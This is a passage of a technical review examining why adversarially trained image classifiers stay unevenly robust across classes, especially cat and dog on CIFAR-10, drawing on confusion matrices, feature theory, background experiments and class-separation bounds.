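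The gap between classes depends a lot on the attack. When the attack changes from FGSM to PGD, the PGD-trained model's accuracy falls by 16.2 points on cats and 9.6 on automobiles. Against changes computed on the undefended network, the same model labels 68.3% of cats correctly, and its best and worst classes differ by only 19.4 points. A weak attack therefore makes the classes look more equally robust than they are.

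Tian and colleagues infer from the stable ranking that the dataset itself plays an important part. That seems right, but all four methods also minimise a loss averaged over the same training images, so the ranking could equally be due partly to this shared objective.

### How much wider the gaps are than after ordinary training

Ordinary training also leaves some classes with more errors than others. To see how much adversarial training adds to this difference, Tian and colleagues trained networks with the same settings but without adversarial examples. They measured the spread in class accuracy by the gap between the best and worst classes and by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the class accuracies from their mean.

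| Dataset | Gap, ordinary training | Gap, adversarial training | Variance, ordinary training | Variance, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| SVHN | 5.5 | 37.1 | 2.8 | 110.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.8 | 52.8 | 10.8 | 284.4 |
| STL-10 | 36.1 | 51.0 | 152.0 | 250.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 115.6 | 212.8 |
| ImageNet | 68.0 | 78.0 | 501.7 | 637.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap is about five times as large after adversarial training, and the variance about 26 times. (Tian and colleagues write 28 times, but their own figures give 26. The gap of 52.8 points is also larger than the 46.3 above because this comparison used a smaller network, a ResNet-18.)

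These ratios overstate the effect of the training, because the ordinary networks are tested on unaltered images and the adversarially trained ones on attacked images. An ordinary network gets about 95% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images right, so accuracy has little room to differ between classes. On the three datasets where ordinary training already leaves large gaps, adversarial training multiplies the variance by less than two. The ImageNet gaps are also somewhat noisy. The test set has only 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes, so the best and worst classes will lie far apart partly by chance.

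An undefended network mislabels nearly every attacked image, so its accuracy would be close to zero for every class, and attacking both networks would not give a better comparison. Adversarial training raises accuracy on attacked images for every class, but far more for some than for others. It reaches 25% for cats and 72% for automobiles.

Other groups found the same disparity around the same time. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues found larger differences between classes after adversarial training than after ordinary training, even though every class had the same number of training images. In *To Be Robust or to Be Fair* (2021), Xu, Liu and colleagues treated the disparity as a fairness problem and proposed a training method that reweights the classes, according to Shah and colleagues.

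### Where 1,000 attacked cats end up

A class's row in the robust confusion matrix shows where its errors go. Tian and colleagues give the full row for the 1,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 test set. Their attack is untargeted and uses Temperature-PGD, their variant of PGD that rescales the model's scores before computing the gradient. The model is evidently their TRADES network, which has the same 26.2% robust accuracy on cats under this attack.

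| Predicted class | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Airplane | 18 | 34 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 |
| Automobile | 4 | 16 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 |

Under attack, the model labels almost as many cat images "dog" as "cat". Dog is the most common wrong label, accounting for 254 of the 738 errors (34%), but the other animal classes together account for 387. A defence that corrected all 254 cat-to-dog errors would raise robust accuracy on cats to about 52%.

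The attack mostly makes existing confusions more frequent. The model mislabels 290 of the cats without any attack, and 30% of those errors go to dog. The attack also hardly changes the order of the wrong classes, though deer and bird swap places, as do horse and airplane, and automobile and ship. For this row at least, a defender could have guessed the open pairs from the model's ordinary mistakes, without running an attack. It would be useful to check this on other classes and models, because a table of ordinary mistakes takes almost no compute to produce.

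The model labels 97 of the 738 misclassified cat images (about 13%) as vehicles, although vehicles make up four of the nine wrong classes. Errors that cross from animals to vehicles are therefore uncommon, but they still occur for about one in ten attacked cat images.

Because the attack was untargeted, these counts are only lower limits on how often a targeted attack would succeed. An attack aimed at dog should succeed on at least 25% of the cats, and perhaps on many more. Cat to ship may still be open despite its low count.

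The exact counts also vary between models. In another CIFAR-10 matrix from Tian and colleagues, 200 cat images are classified as dogs. To investigate why the pair stays open, they used that matrix to test what happens when dogs are absent from training, and they also changed the backgrounds of the cat images.

### Mirrored pairs and two groups of classes

Tian and colleagues found that the robust confusion matrices of all six datasets are roughly symmetric. Models that often misclassify one class as another also often make the reverse error. In SVHN, this happens with 6 and 8, which have similar shapes. In CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the most common confusions are within two groups, animals and vehicles. Confusions between the groups are rare, and in STL-10 almost no dog images are classified as trucks.

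The symmetry can only be approximate, because the number of errors differs between classes. Under the same attack as in the cat table, the TRADES model mislabels 738 of 1,000 cats but 570 of 1,000 dogs. The ratio can be larger for automobiles and trucks. The model labels 80.0% of attacked automobiles correctly, so it can mislabel at most 20% of them as trucks. It labels 64.9% of attacked trucks correctly, so it could mislabel up to about 35% of them as automobiles. A pair and its reverse tend to be open together, but an attacker may still find one direction much easier.

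*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) provides the most direct evidence that targeted attacks find the same groups. The study trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and one without, attacked both using each of the nine wrong classes as a target, and recorded the success rate for each pair of source and target classes. The success rates formed blocks that matched the division into animals and vehicles. Moving an image to another class in its own group was easier than moving it to a class in the other group.

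The blocks of similar classes stood out especially in the adversarially trained network. This suggests that adversarial training lowers the 90 success rates unevenly. It seems to close most of the pairs that join an animal and a vehicle, but leave many of the pairs of animals open.

The pattern also appears in models from different research groups. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) attacked 17 of the most robust CIFAR-10 models of the time with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The confusion matrix, averaged over the models, again showed classes confused mainly in pairs.

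All 17 models also mislabelled the same 2,471 of the 10,000 test images under attack, and all 17 labelled another 3,319 correctly. If each model had failed on a random half of the test set, we would expect all 17 to mislabel fewer than one image in common. An attacker who knows which images one robust model gets wrong therefore knows a good deal about which ones another is likely to get wrong. The weakness of a class pair is also concentrated in certain images. Attacks easily change the label of some cat images on every model, but fail on other cat images on every model.

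### GF-Score and the 2026 picture

Most of this evidence is from 2021, and robust models have improved since. GF-Score, which Shah and colleagues published in April 2026, covers 22 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. Seventeen are CIFAR-10 models built to withstand changes measured by the Euclidean norm, and five are ImageNet models.

GF-Score involves no attack. For an image x with true class y, it uses the model's confidence in each class, a number between 0 and 1, and computes

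g(x) = √(π/2) · max( confidence in y − highest confidence in any other class, 0 )

The score of a class is the average of g(x) over images of that class. Suppose the model classifies a cat image with confidence 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. Multiplying the difference, 0.2, by √(π/2), about 1.25, gives a g(x) of 0.25. The theory behind the score guarantees that no change to the image with a Euclidean norm below 0.25 can alter the label. If dog is ahead of cat, the image is already misclassified and scores zero. The images come from a generative model, which produces new pictures resembling the dataset, so the result also depends on how well that model generates each class.

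Cat is one of the two weakest classes in all 17 CIFAR-10 models. It has the lowest score in 13 of them, and dog has the lowest in the other four. In those four, cat scores at most 0.015 above dog, and in one the two are tied to three decimals. These differences are far smaller than the error of up to 0.069 that Shah and colleagues allow for with 1,000 images per class, so they are too small to show reliably which of the two classes is weaker. Automobile has the highest score in ten models, horse in five and truck in two.

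GF-Score measures guaranteed confidence margins rather than attack success, and the guarantees are very loose. One model has an average score of 0.086, which is the average size of the changes its guarantee covers. Yet according to RobustBench, that model still labels 66% of test images correctly when an attacker may make changes of up to 0.5. The score also doesn't show which pairs stay open, because it subtracts the confidence of the strongest rival class without recording which class that was.

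The earlier finding that models with better overall scores tend to have wider gaps needs some care for the same reason. Compare the model that has the smallest gap with the one that has the highest average score:

| Model | Average score | Weakest class | Strongest class | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu2020 | 0.105 | 0.047 (dog) | 0.158 (horse, truck) | 0.111 |
| Augustin, WideResNet, extra data | 0.526 | 0.335 (cat) | 0.654 (automobile) | 0.319 |

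The gap is almost three times as wide in the second model, but that model's weakest class scores twice as high as the first model's strongest class. Relative to the average, the second model is more even. Across the 17 models, the absolute gap tends to grow with robustness, while the Gini coefficient, a relative measure of inequality, mostly shrinks.

Differences in confidence also make the comparison less clear. Wu2020 and Augustin2020 have almost the same robust accuracy on RobustBench, 73.7% and 72.9%, but their average scores are 0.105 and 0.488. Most of that difference must come from how confident their outputs are, and a model that spreads its confidence across many classes will have small gaps as well as small scores. If we replace the score with measured robust accuracy, the correlation with the absolute gap across the 17 models is still positive, at about 0.55. So the gap probably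 does tend to widen as robust accuracy rises, although the weak classes also improve, by fewer points than the strong ones.

On ImageNet, two of the five models have at least one class with a score that rounds to 0.000, despite respectable averages. The models may have no robustness on those classes, or the generated images of those classes may be poor.

### The best current models

The accuracy of plain adversarial training on attacked images has barely changed in five years. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) used the method as a baseline, training a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and testing it with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning. Averaged over three runs, the network correctly labelled 85.1% of unaltered images and 51.6% of attacked images. Five years earlier, Tian and colleagues had measured 52.1% for the same method under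 a somewhat weaker attack. The best of six other training methods in the 2026 comparison reached 56.2% on attacked images with the same basic image augmentation.

The leaderboard's top models do far better. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench for the usual max-norm budget of 8/255. Their average robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 53.4%. The best, by Amini and colleagues, is a very large WideResNet that uses a technique called MeanSparse. It reaches 75.28% and labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. None of the 98 models is newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), which appeared a month before *VanillaBench*, ranks a model by Bartoldson and colleagues first. The two models have the same architecture, and the rankings may come from different versions of the leaderboard.

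A brief search found no figures by class or class pair for either model. A model could score 75.28% overall while failing on every cat image if it averaged about 84% on the other classes.

If cats still make up about 16% of the errors, as they did under all four methods in 2021, the record model would label about 60% of attacked cats correctly. That would be more than twice the figure for PGD training, but still 15 points below the model's average. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from much weaker models, and cats' share of the errors could have risen or fallen since then.

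The record model mislabels 24.72% of the test images, and all 17 models in 2021 failed on the same 24.71% of them. The attacks were different, so the similar totals may mean nothing, but the overlap between the two sets is worth checking. If they are largely the same images, much of the progress since 2021 has come from images on which earlier models disagreed, and the hardest images are as vulnerable as before.

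### When one class absorbs the errors

Patterns other than mirrored pairs are also possible. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to hyperspectral images, in which each pixel records the brightness of the ground in many narrow wavelength bands, often hundreds. The classifier uses these measurements to label what covers the ground at each point, such as meadow, asphalt or bare soil.

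On a scene of Pavia University in Italy, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training correctly labelled 97.1% of unaltered inputs, and 75.3% under 50-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. It mislabelled inputs from many classes as "Meadows", rather than confusing pairs of similar classes, and a disproportionate number of these errors came from bare soil. On a second scene, the Salinas Valley in California, the errors were concentrated in "Grapes untrained", a type of vineyard. This concentration was already present on unaltered inputs, and attacks made it worse.

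In a robust confusion matrix, this pattern appears as one crowded column, whereas the CIFAR-10 matrix has matching cells on either side of the diagonal. The direction of an attack therefore matters much more here than it does in CIFAR-10. An attacker can easily get bare soil labelled as meadow, but the matrix is no evidence that getting meadow labelled as bare soil is equally easy.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the attack's effect on the spectra. They treat the average spectrum of each class as a vector and measure its angle to those of the other classes. A larger angle means that the class is easier to tell apart. Under attack, the average angle fell from 65° to 50° for Meadows and from 71° to 54° for bare soil. Both classes become harder to separate from the others, but the similar decreases don't explain why the errors tend towards Meadows.

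Class size may be a better explanation. Meadows is by far the largest class in the Pavia scene, and Grapes untrained is the largest in Salinas. When the input doesn't clearly indicate a class, a classifier minimizes its average loss by predicting the most common one. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so class size can't favor any of them. One of the remedies that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues propose is to give extra weight to rare classes. This improved robust accuracy on all four of their scenes, which is consistent with class size being a cause.

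They attribute the pattern mainly to the hyperspectral data, because they did not find it on two sets of ordinary satellite photographs, EuroSAT and SAT-4, where errors were spread more evenly after adversarial training. A test on a hyperspectral scene with equally large classes would help separate the two explanations. Until someone runs one, a defender with unbalanced data should check for a crowded column as well as for similar pairs.

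## Similar classes and the features they share

The usual explanation for open pairs such as cat and dog is that similar classes share most of their features. A feature is anything a network can measure in an image, from the outline of an ear to a faint pattern in the pixels. Few features distinguish a cat from a dog, and an attacker can reverse some of them within the budget. Adversarial training discourages the network from using the reversible ones. The remaining features separate the two classes by only a small margin, so an attacker can still make the network misclassify many cats as dogs. A cat and a truck differ in many more features, and enough of those differences survive an attack for the network to distinguish most of the images.

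### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supplied the definitions that later work builds on. Take two classes and write the label y as +1 for one and −1 for the other. A feature f turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the whole dataset. It is useful if

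E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

so that the number tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is robust if it stays useful after the attacker has made the worst permitted change:

E[ min over δ in S of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

Because the definitions compare two classes, the same feature can be robust for one pair and useless for another. Wheels separate cats from trucks but don't help distinguish cats from dogs.

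An invented example shows what this does to a pair. Suppose cats and dogs differ in texture and in shape. Texture has a ρ of 0.8, but the attacker can shift it by 1.0, so under attack it averages −0.2. Shape has a ρ of only 0.5, but the attacker can shift it by just 0.3, which leaves 0.2. Cats and trucks differ far more in shape, with a ρ of 0.9. If the values within each class follow a bell curve, a classifier that uses a single feature makes these errors:

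| Pair and feature | Errors without an attack | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog, texture | 9% | 63% |
| Cat and dog, shape | 28% | 41% |
| Cat and truck, shape | 2% | 8% |

Ordinary training makes a model rely on texture to tell cats from dogs, because texture gives fewer errors on clean images. Adversarial training makes it rely on shape instead and cuts the errors under attack from 63% to 41%. The pair is still five times as exposed as cat and truck, although the attacker can shift shape by the same amount in both cases. As in the linear margin formula, the correct class's lead for cats and dogs is small compared with how much the attacker can reduce it.

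### Evidence that networks use both kinds

To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which only those features match the labels. They altered each image slightly until an undefended network assigned it to a different, chosen class, then labelled it as that class. The training set looks mislabelled to a person, but a new network trained on it did well on the unaltered test images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that predict the classes.

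In one version, each class is always given its own fixed wrong label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* by moving each label one place down the list, which on CIFAR-10 turns cats into "deer" and dogs into "frogs". A network that relied on visible shapes would learn to label cats as deer and would misclassify the original test images. The new network still classified many of them correctly, so it had learned the faint patterns of deer from pictures of cats.

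Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in nearly the same way. They gave the new image the training image's label. Ordinary training on these new images, with no adversarial examples, produced a network with good accuracy on clean and attacked test images. When they built the images with an undefended network instead, the network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness. This suggests that the adversarially trained network had largely stopped using the non-robust features.

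Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, argue that if a targeted attack computed on one network also works on a second, the two networks probably use similar features. They computed attacks on ImageNet networks adversarially trained with different budgets. Attacks computed on an undefended network succeeded 40.0% of the time against VGG16, another undefended network. The success rate rose to 78.8% when the first network had been trained with a tiny Euclidean budget of 0.1, but fell to 62.4% at a budget of 1. They suggest that with enough adversarial training, a network ignores many of the non-robust features that undefended networks rely on, so attacks computed on it don't change those features.

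None of these experiments compares similar pairs with dissimilar ones. The closest evidence that similar classes have small margins comes from Tian and colleagues, who measured how evenly adversarially trained networks spread their confidence over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. In every defended network they examined, the spread was more even for animals than for vehicles. It was most even for deer, followed by cats. An even spread means the true class has only a small lead, but a small lead doesn't always make an image easy to push into another class. The network trained with HE spread its confidence far more evenly than the others and still had the highest robust accuracy under PGD.

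### Attacks that change no features

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example, and cite counterexamples by Preetum Nakkiran. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights.

The test for telling bugs from changed features uses four more copies of the attacked network, trained from different random starting weights. An attack that changes real features should affect the copies too. The score is the distance the copies' average output moves between the original and the altered image, divided by the typical difference in that output between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the attack changes the output about as much as switching between real images of those classes would. A score near 0 indicates a bug.

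Crawford and colleagues also randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated or recoloured the altered images. Ordinary PGD examples kept the target label about 95% of the time, but about 86% of the examples designed not to affect the copies went back to the true label.

On undefended networks, many successful attacks with very small budgets were bugs, while attacks with larger budgets mostly changed features. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well. The attacker needed a budget of about 32/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on SVHN to change these networks' features substantially.

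Isolated blind spots are therefore unlikely to be the main reason some class pairs stay open to evasion. But 32/255 is four times the usual budget of 8/255, at which adversarially trained networks already mislabel about half of all attacked images. Perhaps the images that fail at 8/255 start so close to another class that a slight change in their features is enough to get them mislabeled, as the explanation would predict for cats and dogs. Splitting the scores by class pair would test this.

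Crawford and colleagues dispute the claim that the rebuilt images contain only robust features. In their replication, ordinary training on those images gave 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the images still contained non-robust features. Their replication produced some robustness, so the result evidently depends on the perturbation budget, but training on the rebuilt images cannot replace adversarial training.

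*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful more generally. If they were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. But the explanation of open pairs only requires features that help to label the images in one dataset, and the mislabelled training set is good evidence that such features exist.

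### Where untargeted attacks land

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, but Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, found that the results concentrate on similar classes. When they attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 20-step PGD, more than 40% of the dog images were classified as "cat". An even spread over the nine wrong classes would put at most 11% in each.

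The reason lies in the gradient that the attack follows. Let z be the output of the last hidden layer for image x, and wⱼ the weights that turn z into a score for class j. Let pⱼ be the probability that the network currently gives class j, and let i be the true class. The gradient of the usual loss is

∇ₓL = Σ over j ≠ i of pⱼ · (wⱼ − wᵢ) · ∇ₓz

Hou and colleagues leave out wᵢ because they assume the network assigns the true class a probability of 1. That can't be exactly right, since every other probability would then be zero and the gradient would vanish. Their conclusion still holds with wᵢ included, and a wrong class influences the gradient more when the network assigns it a higher probability.

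Suppose the network gives an image 70% for cat, 20% for dog and 10% for the other eight classes together. Dog then has two thirds of the weight in the sum. If a few attack steps change the probabilities to 50% for cat, 42% for dog and 8% for the rest, dog's share grows to 84%. The untargeted attack soon behaves much like one targeted at dog.

Hou and colleagues support this with a two-dimensional map of the last hidden layer for 1,000 images, in which cats and dogs lie close together. They also checked that no class attracts attacks merely because its weights are larger. Within each of three undefended ResNets, the lengths of the ten weight vectors differ by at most about 7%. In all three, cat has the shortest vector and automobile the longest. Cat is also the least robust class after adversarial training and automobile the most robust, but this may be a coincidence because the vectors differ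 so little in length.

Errors are less concentrated on one class in defended networks. After Hou and colleagues' own form of adversarial training, 30.6% of dog images were still classified as "cat". In the TRADES network that Tian and colleagues attacked, only about a third of the misclassified cats were labeled "dog", and most of the rest were labeled as one of the four other animals. An untargeted attack on a cat image therefore usually results in another animal's label, but not necessarily that of the most similar animal.

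PGD also produces the training examples in adversarial training. It probably pushes cat images towards dog far more often than towards ship, so the network gets the most training on the pairs that stay open to evasion. Too little training is therefore unlikely to explain why cat images can still be pushed to dog. A shortage of robust features that separate the two classes is a better explanation.

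### Removing dogs from the training data

If the dog class makes cat images vulnerable, removing it should make them less vulnerable. Tian and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They recorded which images an adversarially trained network mislabelled under attack, removed one class from the training data, retrained the network, and attacked the same images again.

The original network had labelled 200 attacked cat images as dogs. After Tian and colleagues retrained it without dogs, 119 of these images (about 60%) withstood the attack and kept the label "cat". The researchers had thought it likely that another wrong class would replace "dog", because an image usually has several decision boundaries within the attacker's reach. They found similar relations between automobile and truck and between airplane and ship.

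The network still mislabelled the other 81 images, but Tian and colleagues do not report which labels it gave them. Since "dog" was no longer an answer, the attack must have been able to push the images into another class, probably another animal in most cases. Some images may have been vulnerable to being pushed into several classes from the start, with the confusion matrix recording only the one where the attack ended. Others may have become vulnerable because retraining moved the decision boundaries.

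Preventing all cat-to-dog errors under attack in the TRADES network would raise robust accuracy on cats from 26% to 52% only if none of those cats were misclassified as something else instead. If about 40% of them were, as in the retraining experiment, robust accuracy on cats would reach only about 41%.

The experiment shows where the weakness is but not what causes it. Removing a class also removes a possible error, so the network should do better on cats whether it confuses them with dogs because of their shape, their background or the way training weighs its errors. The experiment also lacks a control. The retrained network had a tenth less training data and new weights, so some of the 200 images might have become robust even if it had been retrained without trucks instead of dogs, or on exactly the same data.

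### Changing the background

Tian and colleagues came closer to testing a cause in their experiments on image backgrounds. They began by observing that adversarially trained networks reach more than 95% robust accuracy on MNIST but only 50% to 60% on CIFAR-10. One possible reason for the gap is that all MNIST digits have the same plain background.

Tian and colleagues added coloured backgrounds to the MNIST training and test images, giving some digits, such as 2 and 3, the same background and others, such as 2 and 5, different ones. The backgrounds had almost no effect on ordinary training. After adversarial training, however, attacks made the model confuse digits that shared a background. The effect was much weaker on unaltered images.

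The shapes of the digits had not changed, so the change in background must have caused the change in the confusions. A background that differs between two digits gives the network an additional way to tell them apart under attack, which a shared background does not. Features unrelated to what a digit means can therefore determine which pairs remain open to evasion.

The large budget favoured this result, though. Tian and colleagues used 0.5, instead of the 0.3 in their other MNIST experiments, to make the relations between classes stand out. A change of 0.5 can turn both black and white pixels the same grey, which leaves little of a digit's shape for the network to use.

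For natural photographs, they sorted the cat images in CIFAR-10 by how confidently the network still recognised them under attack. The most robust cats had pure white backgrounds. They then replaced the background with white in all 1,000 cat test images and attacked the same TRADES network again, without retraining it:

| Predicted class under attack | Original background | White background |
|---|---|---|
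| Cat (correct) | 262 | 403 |
| Dog | 254 | 136 |
| Frog | 139 | 116 |
| Deer | 113 | 80 |
| Bird | 82 | 72 |
| Airplane | 34 | 76 |
| Truck | 33 | 50 |
| Other three classes | 83 | 67 |

Robust accuracy on cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, and the number of cats labelled as dogs fell by almost half. Accuracy without an attack rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. Fewer cats were labelled as each of the other animals, but the number labelled as airplanes more than doubled. A plausible reason is that the network uses a plain background as evidence for "airplane" and against "dog", because many airplanes in the dataset appear against a bright, empty sky.

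Another possible explanation is that a white background restricts the attacker. A white pixel already has the highest possible value, so the attacker can only darken it, which halves the range of changes available across the background. Testing a uniform grey background would show how much of the gain comes from this restriction. Testing dogs on white backgrounds would also help. If the network then mislabelled more of them as cats, white would simply be a cue for "cat" in this dataset, and the gain for cats would come at the expense of dogs.

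Adversarial training does not always make networks rely more on backgrounds. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analyse a simplified case with two features: one that always agrees with the label, as an animal's shape should, and one that usually does, as a background might. The researchers fit a linear classifier, alter the data to attack it, and fit a second classifier to the altered data.

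When the background agreed with the label only moderately often, max-norm changes usually made the second classifier rely less on the background. When the two agreed almost always, the classifier relied less on the background only if the true feature was easier to separate. The true features of cats and dogs are hard to separate, so if this result carries over to photographs, a strongly correlated background would do the most harm to such pairs. Wang and colleagues tested their theory on synthetic data, including with standard adversarial training, and their results do not show how strongly CIFAR-10's backgrounds are correlated with its classes.

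### Why a road is harder to imitate than a bicycle

Robust features may also protect a class from becoming the target of an attack. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, attacks that aimed for "bicycle" succeeded 93.6% of the time on average, while those that aimed for "road" succeeded 40.5%. The success rates for three other targets, "cup", "motorcycle" and "tiger", were between 78.7% and 89.1%. The paper attributes gaps like these to robust features such as colour.

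The averages combine sharply different results for different types of network. "Road" was hard to reach on the five convolutional architectures, which build up an image from small local patterns. On ViT, a transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image directly, the attack reached "road" 93.1% of the time and "bicycle" 97.4%. On Swin, another transformer, it reached "road" 87.1% of the time and "bicycle" 96.2%.

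All of these networks classify the same kinds of images, so the protection depends on which features a network has learned to use, not just on how roads look. The attack's design may also matter, because it computes its changes on a transformer, which may share more features with ViT and Swin than with the convolutional networks.

None of these models was adversarially trained, and the results are for individual target classes, not pairs of classes. They make the robust-features explanation more plausible, but they are not evidence that road would remain a hard target, or bicycle an easy one, in an adversarially trained network.

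### Does similarity cause the weakness?

Similarity predicts well which CIFAR-10 class pairs remain open to evasion, but similar classes tend to share several features. Cats and dogs have similar shapes and textures, and their photographs probably have similar backgrounds. A correlation between similarity and attack success can't show which of these features matters, or whether the cause is something else that accompanies them.

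The digit experiment is the best evidence that shared features play a causal role, because Tian and colleagues changed what the classes shared and the confusions changed accordingly. It also suggests that similarity of meaning only roughly predicts which classes a model confuses. Confusion seems to depend on how many robust features distinguish two classes in the training data, and an accident of how the photos were taken can add or remove such a feature.

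Shared features only partly explain a pair's errors. The resemblance between cats and dogs is the same in both directions, yet the same attack makes the TRADES network mislabel many more cats than dogs. Cats may closely resemble more of the other animals than dogs do, or training may place the boundary closer to cats. Resemblance alone also doesn't explain why errors in the hyperspectral scenes went to the largest class.

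Shared features are probably a real cause of a pair's weakness, but they don't explain which of the two classes is misclassified more often. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the digit experiment with photographs. They could place cats and dogs on different backgrounds in one training set and on the same backgrounds in another, train a network on each, and compare the success of targeted attacks in both directions. If different backgrounds stopped cat-to-dog and dog-to-cat attacks equally well, shared features would account for the pair's weakness. If cats remained much easier to attack than dogs in both networks, the difference between the two directions would need another explanation.

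## Class separation, training data and the limit for any classifier

If some cat and dog images were close enough together, an attacker could turn both into the same picture, and no amount of training could protect the pair from evasion. This doesn't happen in CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget, because the closest images of different classes are more than three times as far apart as the attack would require. So there is a classifier that resists every permitted attack on these images, but adversarial training doesn't find it. A network that resists attacks on its training images often fails to resist them on new images. Even people can't see the labelled class in some attacked images, which sets a different kind of limit on any classifier.

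### Two points on a line

Suppose each input is a single number, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 10. If the attacker can move an input by up to 4, the cat can be anywhere from −4 to 4 and the dog from 6 to 14. A classifier that labels inputs below 5 "cat" and those above 5 "dog" gets both right whatever the attacker does.

With a budget of 6, the cat can reach any point up to 6 and the dog any point down to 4, so the attacker can now move either of them to 5. Whatever answer the classifier gives at 5 is wrong for one of the two.

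If two images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other, their pixel-by-pixel average lies within ε of both, so no classifier can be robust on both images. Such images are in conflict. Which one stays open to attack depends on how the classifier labels the average, not on the conflict itself. If it labels the average of a cat image and a dog image "dog", the cat image is open to an attack towards dog, and the reverse holds if it answers "cat".

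### Distances in image datasets

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets. For every training image they found the nearest training image of a different class, using the max norm, and they did the same for every test image. The smallest distances were:

| Dataset | Budget ε | 2ε | Between training images | From test to training images |
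|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The analysis excludes a handful of faulty images. Three photographs in Restricted ImageNet appear twice, once with the label "cat" and once with the label "dog". No classifier can classify both copies correctly, even without an attack.

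The CIFAR-10 figure is a minimum over all classes, so it applies to cats and dogs too. The perturbation budget could rise to 0.106, or 27/255, before the allowed perturbations of even the two closest training images from different classes overlapped. Overlap between the cat and dog images in the dataset therefore does not explain why the pair remains open to evasion at 8/255.

Yang and colleagues also describe a classifier that would be robust on such data. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An attack at the usual budget moves a CIFAR-10 training image at most 0.031 and leaves it at least 0.181 from every training image of another class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. They conclude that robustness and clean accuracy don't inherently conflict on these datasets, and that current training methods cause the loss of clean accuracy.

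But the separation test is easy to pass. With random labels on the CIFAR-10 images, the smallest distance between training images of different classes fell only to 0.125, still twice what the test requires. The average distance to the nearest image with another label hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. So there is also a classifier that robustly reproduces the random labels, though it would be useless on new images. Passing the test shows that a robust labelling of known images exists, but it doesn't show that the labelling can be learned from examples.

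### How many errors an attacker can force

At larger budgets, conflicts do appear. A single conflict forces one error, but conflicts that share an image can force fewer errors than there are conflicts. Suppose a dog image conflicts with three cat images. A classifier that accepts an error on the dog image can get all three cat images right, so the three conflicts force only one error.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turn this into an exact limit for two classes. Match conflicting images across the classes, using each image at most once, and make as many matches as possible. With k images per class and M matches,

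lowest possible error = M / 2k

Each match forces at least one error, and a classic theorem on matching guarantees that some classifier makes only one error per match. In the example, an attacker can make this classifier mistake one dog for a cat but no cat for a dog. The unavoidable errors can therefore be one-sided when a few images of one class lie among many of the other.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the limit, the lowest possible error for any classifier, from 2,000 training images each of classes 3 and 7 in three datasets. In CIFAR-10, these classes are cats and horses. Under the max norm, the limit for this pair stayed at zero until the budget reached about 0.2, more than six times the usual budget. They chose the two classes arbitrarily and mention similar results for other classes but don't report them.

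Other theorists have shown that adversarial examples are inevitable under certain conditions, as *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) notes. Some of those results assume a classifier that already makes errors without an attack, and they are uninformative below a critical budget, so they don't contradict a limit of zero at small budgets.

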